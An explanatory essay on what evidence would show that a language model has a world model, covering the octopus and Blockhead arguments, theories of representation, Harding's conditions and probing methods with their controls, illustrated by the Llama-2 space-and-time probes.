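# What evidence would show that a language model has a world model and not only correlations

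## What is being claimed, and about what kind of system

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. A *world model* here means an internal structure that preserves relations among the things in some domain and that the system relies on to do its task. A network with a world model of chess would have an internal state that changed in step with the pieces on the board, and it would use that state to choose its moves. People disagree over whether language models contain such structures or have only learned which words tend to appear near each other. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which natural language processing researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some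 non-trivial sense.

Whether a language model has a world model matters for safety, because many safety arguments assume that the model represents its own situation, such as whether it is being tested. If shallow patterns in text produce the same behaviour, a worrying transcript may be weaker evidence than it seems, and good behaviour may not carry over to new circumstances.

The phrase "world model" has other uses, which causes confusion. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no accepted definition. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the phrase usually means a learned predictor of what each action will lead to, which the system uses for planning. Some companies and researchers also apply it to video generators. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that designers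 in reinforcement learning know where the model is, because they supply it or set aside a module to learn it. Language models have no module set aside for this, so if a language model contains a world model, it arose as a by-product of training and researchers have to find it.

### How a language model works

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given the text so far, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. To write a longer passage, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text.

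The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. Most of today's models are *transformers*, whose main mechanism is attention. For each token, a layer computes a weighted mix of information from the tokens around it (in a text generator, from the ones before it). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention lets the numbers for "it" include information from "class".

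A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input. Its *weights* are the strengths of its connections, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. A claim about world models can concern either. Whatever a model has stored about the position of Paris must be in its weights. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) uses a story in which Janet and Penny go to a store to buy Jack a present. If the network keeps track of who is at the store, that information must be in its activations, because the story is new.

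Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, the network processes text and code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. *Post-training* then adapts the base model, first with example conversations and human rankings of its answers, and in newer models also with rewards for completing tasks such as solving a math problem or writing code that runs.

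### The octopus and the lookup table

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define *form* as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to convey. A system trained only on text receives only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text contains enough signal to recover the pairs.

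Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, and can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but its reply, "Cool idea, great job!", is convincing because B used to answer similar messages that way and A supplies the meaning. The octopus fails when a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon.

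The octopus story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus's words do not refer to anything, however good its replies are. The second is a prediction that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Bender and Koller gave the bear example to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give serviceable advice about bears and sticks. This counts against the prediction, but less than it may seem to, because the internet is full of advice about bears, unlike the cable traffic, and current chatbots have had more than form to learn from. Bender and Koller had already conceded that pictures or records of interaction alongside text could teach some meaning, and that even a collection of Java code contains unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs (though they thought a human would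 have to equip the learner to recognise them).

Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not get by on memory alone, because people keep finding new things to say and it would have to store infinitely many replies. The philosopher Ned Block had already worked out a finite version. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. Their machine, now called Blockhead, takes the first typed sentence, picks at random a listed conversation that begins with it, and prints the next line. After each new message, it repeats this with the whole conversation so far. It can converse sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the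 system produces it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Language models are not Blockheads, machines that look up each reply in a stored list of conversations, because the list would be far too long for them to store. Block considers the objection that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation uses a hundred. The list then needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. This did not trouble Block, because his argument needed only a logically possible machine, but a network with at most some trillions of weights could not hold such a list. Millière and Buckner add that language models recite some training passages word for word but also produce text that appears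 nowhere in their training data.

Block's argument still shows that two systems can produce the same outputs but work completely differently inside. As a small-scale example, Li and colleagues point out that one could easily write a program that looks up every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table and returns the resulting board. The program would never make a mistake, but it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game.

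A system can also fall between a lookup table and a world model. It can interpolate, giving answers close to those that were right for similar training examples, or it can rely on many shortcuts. Mitchell describes a network for classifying skin lesions that tended to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of malignant lesions. Serious sceptics today usually think language models do something like this on a vastly larger scale.

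### Why "world model or correlations" is a bad choice

During pretraining, a network can learn only from regularities in text. Learning from correlations does not rule out having a world model, so experiments are needed to find out whether a network has one. For example, railway timetables contain only names and times that occur together, but someone who had nothing else could use them to map the railway. They could work out which stations lie on which line, in what order, and roughly how far apart they are.

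Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, suggest how something similar might happen in a language model. The model has far too few weights to store its training text, so training has to compress it. One good way to compress descriptions of a process is to find the few variables that govern it and how they depend on one another, which also helps with prediction. For example, a system that represents something like gravity can store text about falling objects in less space. Yildirim and Paul call it a leap of faith to suppose that this happens across ordinary language. They note that a body of text can be compressed in many ways, most of which approximate its statistics without recovering whatever produced it.

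They also give an example of how the difference could show up in a model's answers. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, GPT-4 chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. A system that compared how familiar the phrases sound might well answer this way, but a system that worked out the forces should give the same answer to both questions. This is one pair of questions put to a 2023 model, so it illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence.

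Li and colleagues emphasise that *co-occurrence statistics*, counts of which words appear near which, already contain a rough picture of some parts of the world, including geography and which capital belongs to which country. This also blurs the distinction between correlations and a world model, since the same numbers can be only co-occurrence statistics and still contain a map.

The useful question is which internal structure the model uses to produce its answer. Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Researchers can get better evidence by altering an internal state and watching how the output changes, as they did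 with Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

### Inferring too much from the training objective

A language model's training objective does not settle whether it has a world model. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that, because engineers train these systems to predict the next token, predicting the next token is all they do. They object that this ignores post-training, which optimises the network for other things, and that it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. "It just multiplies matrices" fails in the same way, because it is equally true of networks with and without a world model and so cannot help to tell them apart.

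Grammar provides a modest example. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a network has to favour "are" over "is", although the nearest noun is singular. In a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at agreement. Its predictions evidently depended on an internal state that tracked singular and plural. Grammatical number is a fact about the sentence and not about any keys, so this shows only that the objective of predicting tokens leaves room for internal structure.

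The training objective does not prove that a language model has a world model either. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict text accurately is learning a world model. Andreas makes the more careful claim that a good way to generate text, and perhaps the only truly reliable one, is to infer the situation the text describes, run it forward, and describe the result. He may well be right, but training rewards any method that lowers the prediction error, including shortcuts that fail in rare cases. Language models have never been perfectly reliable, so they need not work this way. One has to examine the trained network to learn which method it uses.

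### Maps, orreries and simulators

The term "world model" covers claims of very different strength, so people who use it can misunderstand each other. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism has in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of the things it could do there, and so can try out alternatives before it acts. On this view, thought translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction or an act. For Craik, a model has a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, but it doesn't have to look like it. Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it added up oscillations so that its output rose and fell as the water did.

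Yildirim and Paul's definition is a modern descendant. They define world models as "causal abstractions" of real things and processes that preserve the structure of what they represent, meaning that relations among the internal states mirror relations among the outside things. "Causal" here means that the model captures, at an abstract level, how the real process works. A later version of the definition, which Mitchell quotes, also calls the representations "behaviorally efficacious", meaning that they affect what the system does. This is a separate requirement, because a representation could capture how a process works without affecting the system's behavior, and vice versa.

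Both definitions require a lot. Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree and sorts models by the questions they can be used to answer, with the solar system as the example. A printed map shows which planet is largest and which is nearest the sun, but not where anything will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can show when the planets will next line up. It cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because its maker built today's orbits into the gears. Answering that question requires a simulator that computes the motions from gravity, which takes much more to set up and run. In Mitchell's summary of the written version of the scheme, a lookup table ranks below all of these.

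The scheme gives three levels of claim about a language model. Suppose the model reads instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, a task that Andreas's group has used.

| Grade | What the claim says | What it would take with the beakers |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the current state | Internal states correspond to how things stand now | At each step the activations carry what is in each beaker |
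| Coherent account of change | The states also update correctly and consistently | Two different series of pourings that end with the same contents lead to equivalent states, with the same moves open afterwards |
| Simulator | The system can run the structure on cases that have not happened | It works out the contents had someone skipped the second pouring, or under a new rule for mixing colours |

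Evidence for one grade does not carry over to the next. Li and colleagues restrict their definition to the map type and leave the effects of actions to later work. Craik's working models belong further down the table, as does most of what people imagine when they hear "world model". Many disputes arise when people headline a result at the first grade as if it were at the third.

In August 2024 Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries in ordinary text generation, and thought they began to move higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. Mitchell knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation. Both judgments concern models that are now well out of date. They also average over domains, which is risky because even a single model can do well in one domain and poorly in another. On a benchmark from Andreas's group, models of the time did fairly well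 on social situations but struggled with spatial questions, such as which side of Ellie the piano is on after she turns left. A claim that a model "has a world model" can be tested only if it names the domain and the grade.

Maps and orreries need someone to read them, and the analogy tends to hide the question of who or what does this when the map is inside a brain or a machine. Mitchell raises this question and considers it poorly understood. In a language model, only the rest of the network's computations, chiefly the later layers, could use the map. If none of them depend on it, an outside researcher may be the only one who ever reads it.

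## Deciding what a claim to represent the world requires

Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a representation, and in that sense every network has representations. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually reserve the word for an internal state that is about something, called its *content*, and that can be right or wrong about it. The claim that a language model represents a chessboard can explain why the model makes good or bad moves only if "represents" has this narrower sense.

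Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent what it does. A result that is enough to show representation under one theory can be almost irrelevant under another, so anyone judging whether a language model represents the world has to choose a theory, or at least know which theory makes an experiment relevant.

### Theories of content

The simplest theories are informational. Smoke carries information about fire, and on these theories an internal state is about something because it carries information about it in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a strict version from the philosopher Fred Dretske: a state carries the information that p only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Other theorists accept a state that merely raises the probability. For a network, one can measure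 the amount as the mutual information between a property Z and the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If the property is whether a sentence's subject is singular, and half the sentences in a test have singular subjects, then H(Z) is one bit, and activations that always reveal the answer carry one bit of information about it. To show that activations carry such information, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations.

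Carrying information is an easy condition to meet, however. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that if it were enough, a person's heart rate would represent that person's excitement. The condition also leaves it unclear what is being represented. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, and the correlations don't settle which of these it represents. Baker and colleagues describe two stricter concepts, one requiring that the system could use the information and the other that it actually does. They don't rank the three concepts, since each suits some kind of research. But a world model is by definition something the system relies on, so a claim about one needs evidence of actual use.

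Structural theories hold that a state gets its content from its relations to other states. A dot on a road map stands for Cardiff partly because of where it lies relative to the other dots. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists Robert Cummins, Chris Swoyer, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, William Ramsey, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, and Nicholas Shea among the developers of this approach. Some structuralists think only structure can ground a representation, while others think correlation can too. Most agree that the internal relations must match external ones and that the system must use this match to succeed at something.

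Teleosemantic theories, which go back to Ruth Millikan, hold that a state's content depends on its function, which is what a history of selection has shaped it to do. An assessor who holds such a theory has to examine a language model's training as well as its activations, just as they would consider evolution and learning in an animal. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection for the theory to apply, because training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error.

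Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes Frances Egan's view as deflationary: she treats mental content as something the theorist posits, not something intrinsic to the state. On this view, a researcher who has worked out how a network chooses its moves may add that certain activations "represent the board". This gloss can help explain the network's success, but no further fact makes it correct. Wu notes that something must still make one system eligible for the gloss and another not. The obvious candidates are facts about what the states do, so a deflationist still needs most of the same experiments.

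Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet key conditions from each of the informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic traditions, but their evidence is uneven. For structure, they cite a finding that similarities among a model's activations for colour words partly mirror similarities among the colours. Williams does not accept this finding as sufficient, because it leaves open whether the model uses the similarities among its activations. The reason for requiring evidence of use is a logical argument that is almost a century old.

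### Three cities and three states

A *structural correspondence* is a map from internal states to outside things that preserves relations. Let V be a relation among the states and H a relation among the things. A map f is a structural correspondence between them if, for every pair of states,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) holds exactly when H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) holds.

Lisbon, Berlin and Kyiv lie in that order from west to east. Suppose each name produces a different state in a network, and one number in these states is 0.2 for Lisbon, 0.5 for Berlin and 0.9 for Kyiv. Let f pair each state with its city, let V be "has a lower number than" and let H be "lies west of". Lisbon's state has a lower number than Berlin's, and Lisbon lies west of Berlin. The same is true of Berlin and Kyiv, and of Lisbon and Kyiv. No other ordered pair stands in either relation, so f preserves the order.

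The numbers for the cities do not preserve distance. Lisbon and Berlin are about 22 degrees of longitude apart, and Berlin and Kyiv only about 17, but the numbers for Lisbon and Berlin are closer together. Anyone who claims a structural correspondence therefore has to name the relation that is preserved.

Now suppose the numbers are 0.5 for Lisbon, 0.9 for Berlin and 0.2 for Kyiv. "Has a lower number than" no longer matches "lies west of". We can still get a match by defining a new relation, R, that holds only from Lisbon's state to Berlin's, from Berlin's to Kyiv's, and from Lisbon's to Kyiv's. R may seem contrived, but in logic any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Three states form nine ordered pairs (including each state with itself), which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible relations. However we pair the states with the cities, exactly one of these relations will match "lies west of".

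We learn almost nothing from the claim that some mapping exists between a language model's states and the world. Such a mapping exists for any domain, given enough items to pair up, and a language model has a huge number of possible states. The mathematician Max Newman raised the same objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know the physical world only through its structure. Newman replied that if this means only that some relations with the right structure exist, we know little more about the world than how many things it contains.

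The usual reply is to restrict which relations count. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (Shea, 2014) proposes that a correspondence can help to fix content only if the system uses it. The relation R fails this test unless something in the network responds to it. An observer defined R by listing pairs, and the network's later layers have no access to the list.

### Exploiting a correspondence

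Following Shea, Williams divides exploitation into two questions. The first, *causal sensitivity*, is whether later processing responds to the internal relation. Shea's example is that neurons differ slightly in hue. Some pairing of a person's neurons with things in their surroundings may well make the differences in hue mirror a relation among those things. But no process in the brain responds to these differences, so the hues represent nothing.

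In the example of the cities, suppose the network has to identify which of two cities lies farther west, and a later layer compares their numbers. If an experimenter swaps the numbers for Lisbon and Berlin, the network should now place Berlin farther west. It would not be enough for each state to affect the output on its own. A network might use Lisbon's state only to produce the word "Portugal" and Berlin's only to produce "Germany". Changing either state would then change the output, even though the order of the numbers had no effect. Williams makes a similar point about a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, which traced the effects of particular activations on a model's output but did not examine relations between activations.

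*Success relevance* concerns the things in the world that a system's internal states correspond to. A correspondence counts only if the system does better at its task when the match is closer and worse when it is looser. Distances in the activity of a frog's brain might, by chance, correspond to distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain may even be sensitive to the distances in its own activity. But the asteroids have nothing to do with catching flies, so the correspondence doesn't help explain how the frog does it.

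This condition can distinguish between two correspondences that look the same. Lisbon, Berlin and Kyiv come in the same order by time zone as by longitude, so numbers in that order match both. The two orders differ for Madrid and London, because Madrid is farther west but its clocks are an hour ahead. If the network's numbers put London before Madrid and it then gets the longitude question wrong, it was probably relying on time zones. Williams raises the general worry that a match with one structure can be a side effect of a match with another, which is the real explanation. For a language model, the obvious rival structure is the pattern of words in its training text. Showing that training on text can yield content about anything else requires separate evidence.

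The standard example of an exploited correspondence comes from the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. Its *place cells* each fire mostly when the rat is in one particular spot. This alone is only a correlation between cells and places. The connections between the cells resemble a map, because cells for neighbouring spots excite one another strongly and tend to fire together. In several models of route planning, the rat can run this network "offline", without moving, to find the shortest way to a goal. A short chain of cells, each exciting the next, then stands for a short path.

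If these models are right, place cells meet both conditions. Planning depends on how strongly the cells excite one another, and it finds good routes only to the extent that those strengths match how close together the cells' places are. The models also predict that if an experimenter could strengthen the connection between the cells for two distant places, the rat would set off on a shortcut that does not exist. The models are still hypotheses about how rats plan, but they show what a complete case for representation would contain, including what a mistake would look like.

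### How a representation can be wrong

Explaining how a representation can be wrong is difficult. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state that flies cause and bees occasionally cause too. If the state is about whatever reliably causes it, its content is "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a test that any theory of representation has to pass. Purely informational theories have trouble passing it, since whatever causes an apparent error can be counted as part of what the state is about. Baker and colleagues give the human example of seeing a face in an electrical outlet. If outlets produced the same activity as faces in the brain's face area, that activity would carry accurate information about "a face or something that looks like one".

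A representation that could never be wrong would also explain much less. We say that a model represents the board partly to explain its illegal moves as well as its legal ones. For instance, it may have made an illegal move because it represented a piece as being on the wrong square.

Most naturalistic theories solve the problem by distinguishing what causes a state from its function, or what the state is for. The frog still has its state because the state helped its ancestors feed on flies, and bees played no part in that. The state's function is therefore to detect flies, and it is wrong when a bee sets it off. Millière and Buckner argue that a learning process can also give a state a function, and that designers' intentions might do so for some artificial systems.

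Appealing to function leaves some room for dispute about what a state represents. Williams, following Shea, says that frogs snap at little black flying things, but that the habit persisted because those things were flies, or food. A snap at a black speck that is not food is then a failure. Karen Neander, whose view Goldstein and Levinstein describe, holds that the corresponding states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects. On her account, a toad that snaps at a bee has represented it correctly, even though the snap turns out badly for the toad.

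The same ambiguity can arise with a language model. Before calling one of its errors a misrepresentation, an assessor has to say what the internal state was for. The evidence for that has to come from what training rewarded, because the activations alone are not enough to settle it. Wu sets a stricter standard, requiring the error to count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not only to an observer. It isn't clear what would meet this standard in a language model whose weights no longer change.

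### Harding's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into experiments. The setup divides a network at some layer, so that the earlier part converts an input into activations and the rest converts the activations into an output. The activations represent a property of the input, such as whether its subject is singular, if they meet three conditions:

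- **Information.** The activations bear information about the property. The test is whether someone can train a probe that predicts the property on inputs that were not in its training set.
- **Use.** The network uses this information for its task. The test is to edit the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, and see whether the output gets worse in an expected way.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. The test is to take a case where the network fails, edit the activations towards the true value, and see whether the output improves in an expected way.

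Removing information from a model is evidence that the model used it only if the output changes in an expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number leaves the two at about 50% each, that is good evidence that the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it may be doing worse at the task, but it still favors the singular, so the result is no evidence that the edit removed number information the model was using.

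The edits must also leave the other information in the activations unchanged. Harding describes an edit that reduces the information about grammatical number but also scrambles the information about the sentence's structure. The model might then choose the wrong verb because the structural information was scrambled, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had been using the information about number. Nobody can check every other property, so Harding offers the tests as an ideal that real experiments approach to varying degrees. The conditions are building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

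Millière and Buckner use subject-verb agreement as an example. The experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about number already provides evidence on whether the model uses that information. Testing for misrepresentation requires a sentence that the model gets wrong. Suppose it continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". The experimenter first checks whether a probe classifies the subject as plural. If it does, the experimenter shifts the activations towards values the probe would classify as singular, changing as little else as possible. If the model now writes "is", that is fairly good evidence that its internal state misrepresented the subject as plural and that this caused the error.

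The probe may instead classify the subject as singular even though the model wrote "are". In that case, the information was probably correct and later layers used it wrongly. Baker and colleagues call this misuse, and compare it to wearing prism glasses that shift the apparent position of things. The wearer's visual system still has good information about an object's location, but the wearer reaches to one side of the object. If the probe classifies the subject as plural and correcting the activations doesn't change the verb, either the error has another cause or the edit missed the information that later layers depend on.

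Millière and Buckner add that information and use alone do not distinguish a representation from a link in a causal chain. The test for misrepresentation helps only once a theory defines what counts as correct. That is easy to define for grammar, because everyone agrees that "key" is singular and training clearly rewards getting the verb right. It will be harder to define for a state that supposedly represents honesty or being tested.

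*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions tie representation to a particular task. The same activations might then represent number in one task but not in another, which makes the resulting explanations less general. The paper also drops the misrepresentation condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success. For example, an animal might often flee from predators that are not there. Baker and colleagues point out that false alarms harm it far less than missing a real predator would, so more accurate alarms would not necessarily help it.

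The second objection is a good reason not to treat a failed correction as proof that nothing was wrong with the state. The first has less force when assessing evidence, and the paper does not consider task-relativity a serious fault given Harding's purposes. Every experiment uses some task, and naming it discourages readers from assuming that a state which guides a model's answers to quiz questions also guides how it writes code.

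### A checklist

These are the questions to ask of any claim that a language model represents something:

1. **Scope.** Which internal state is supposed to represent which property or relation, in which task? Is the claim about a map of the current state, a coherent account of change or a simulator?
2. **Information.** Can a probe predict the property on new inputs, and does its success depend on something the network has learned?
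3. **Structure.** Which relation among the states matches which relation in the domain, and did the researchers have a reason to pick it other than that it matched?
4. **Causal sensitivity.** Does changing the internal relation change the output as predicted, while leaving unrelated behaviour alone?
5. **Success relevance.** Does the model do worse as the match gets worse, and could a different structure, such as the statistics of its training text, explain its success equally well?
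6. **Error.** When the model makes a mistake, does the state have the wrong value, and does correcting it repair the output?
7. **Function.** What in the model's training would have favoured a state that tracks this property over one that tracks something correlated with it?

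## Reading a state out of the network and ruling out trivial matches

The search for a world model usually begins with a probe. In the best-known example, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict the positions of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models trained by Meta. They left the models' weights unchanged.

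### Training and scoring a probe

For the world map, Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names, latitudes and longitudes of 39,585 places and ran each name through the model. At every layer, they saved the activations at the last token of the name, which were 4,096 numbers per place in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest.

A linear probe predicts latitude by multiplying each of these numbers by a weight and adding up the products. It uses a second set of weights for longitude. Let A be the table of activations, with one row per place, and Y the true coordinates. Training finds the weights W that minimise

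‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit quirks of the training names. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The probe's score comes from names that played no part in its training:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. These are the scores for linear probes 60% of the way through the layers:

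| Names | Number | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

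Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, hardly did better than linear ones. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the place's name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

An R² of 0.9 can still leave large errors. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran the world-map experiment on Llama-2-7B and got about that score, but half the predictions were off by more than about 760 km, roughly the distance from London to Geneva.

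### A definition of a world model

Li and colleagues turn this procedure into a definition. They split the network in two at some layer and relate the activations there to a simplified version of the world. Applied to the world map, their symbols mean the following:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the map experiment |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | The Earth and its places |
| α: W → X | Observation | People giving a place a written name |
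| X | Input | The name |
| f₁: X → Z | Earlier part of the network | The layers before the probe |
| Z | Activations | The 4,096 or 8,192 numbers |
| f₂: Z → Y | Later part of the network | The remaining layers |
| Y | Output | Probabilities for the next token |
| M | Simplified world | Latitude and longitude |
| g: Z → M | Simple readout | The linear probe |
| φ₁: W → M | Simple description of the world | Looking up a place's coordinates |

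The activations contain a world model M if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where ∘ means applying one function after another, starting from the right. In words, there are two routes from a place to a pair of coordinates. One can look the coordinates up, or one can write down the name, feed it to the network and apply the probe. Both routes must give the same answer, at least approximately.

Both g and φ₁ must belong to a class of simple functions that the researcher chose beforehand. If g were unrestricted, a large enough readout could compute the coordinates itself from any activations that still identified the name. An unrestricted φ₁ would let a researcher call whatever g produced a model of the world, which is Newman's objection again.

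Some matches are still trivial under these limits, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if the input did not already contain it in an equally simple form, meaning that no simple function h from X to M satisfies h = g ∘ f₁. In one of their examples, a network receives only repeated measurements of a pendulum's angle. The pendulum's full state is two numbers, its angle and its speed. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, five successive measurements are generally enough to give a smoothly distorted copy of that state. Someone who found this copy in the activations might think the network had discovered the pendulum's state, when the measurements already contained it.

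A world model is *emergent* only if the output does not contain it in a simple form either, so that no simple h from Y to M satisfies h ∘ f₂ = g. It is not surprising to find the reviewer's mood in the activations of a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, which is more surprising.

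A *causal* world model also has to affect the output. In the strict version, M determines the output completely, so that f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂. Li and colleagues think this may be possible for small networks that do clock arithmetic, but not for ChatGPT. In the weaker version, M determines only some aspect of the output, picked out by a function h, so that h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. The neuron for the reviewer's mood meets this weaker condition. The network wrote positive text when Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. For a general language model, Li and colleagues expect at most a *local* world model, which holds for only some kinds of input.

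### Controls for trivial matches

Researchers can test whether training matters by repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. A probe can still do surprisingly well on such a network, because random layers scramble their input without destroying the information in it, and a wide enough layer has a huge number of features for the probe to combine. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) showed this in a simulation that encoded two hidden numbers as 256 random waves and passed these through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly.

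The same thing happens with real text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports results for probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative, run on BERT, a language model from 2018, and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. When the task was labelling parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Beating the random copies shows that the architecture and the probe don't account for the whole score, but it doesn't show what the network learned.

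Kutluozen and colleagues propose also running the probe in reverse, to see how much of the variation in the activations the hidden numbers can explain. In their simulation, the hidden numbers explained a share of about 0.2 for a wide random network and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights, although ordinary probes scored almost perfectly on both. This requirement is too strict for a language model. Its activations have to carry information about grammar, topic and much else, so a map that the model relied on heavily might still account for little of the variation.

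Comparing a probe on the raw input with one on a later layer shows how much the network's layers add. For a language model, the raw input usually means the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network looks up for each token before its first layer. Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's embeddings over each place name and got an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at a later layer. The layers therefore added a good deal, but the embeddings alone gave more than half of the later score. Some of the names also contain location information. About a quarter of those in the world dataset included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Because the embeddings are themselves a product of training, this control shows what the layers add to the embeddings but not how much of the score is due to training.

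The probe may still have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with parts of speech. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be number 17. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

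On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8% respectively, a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise random tags could have memorised the real ones.

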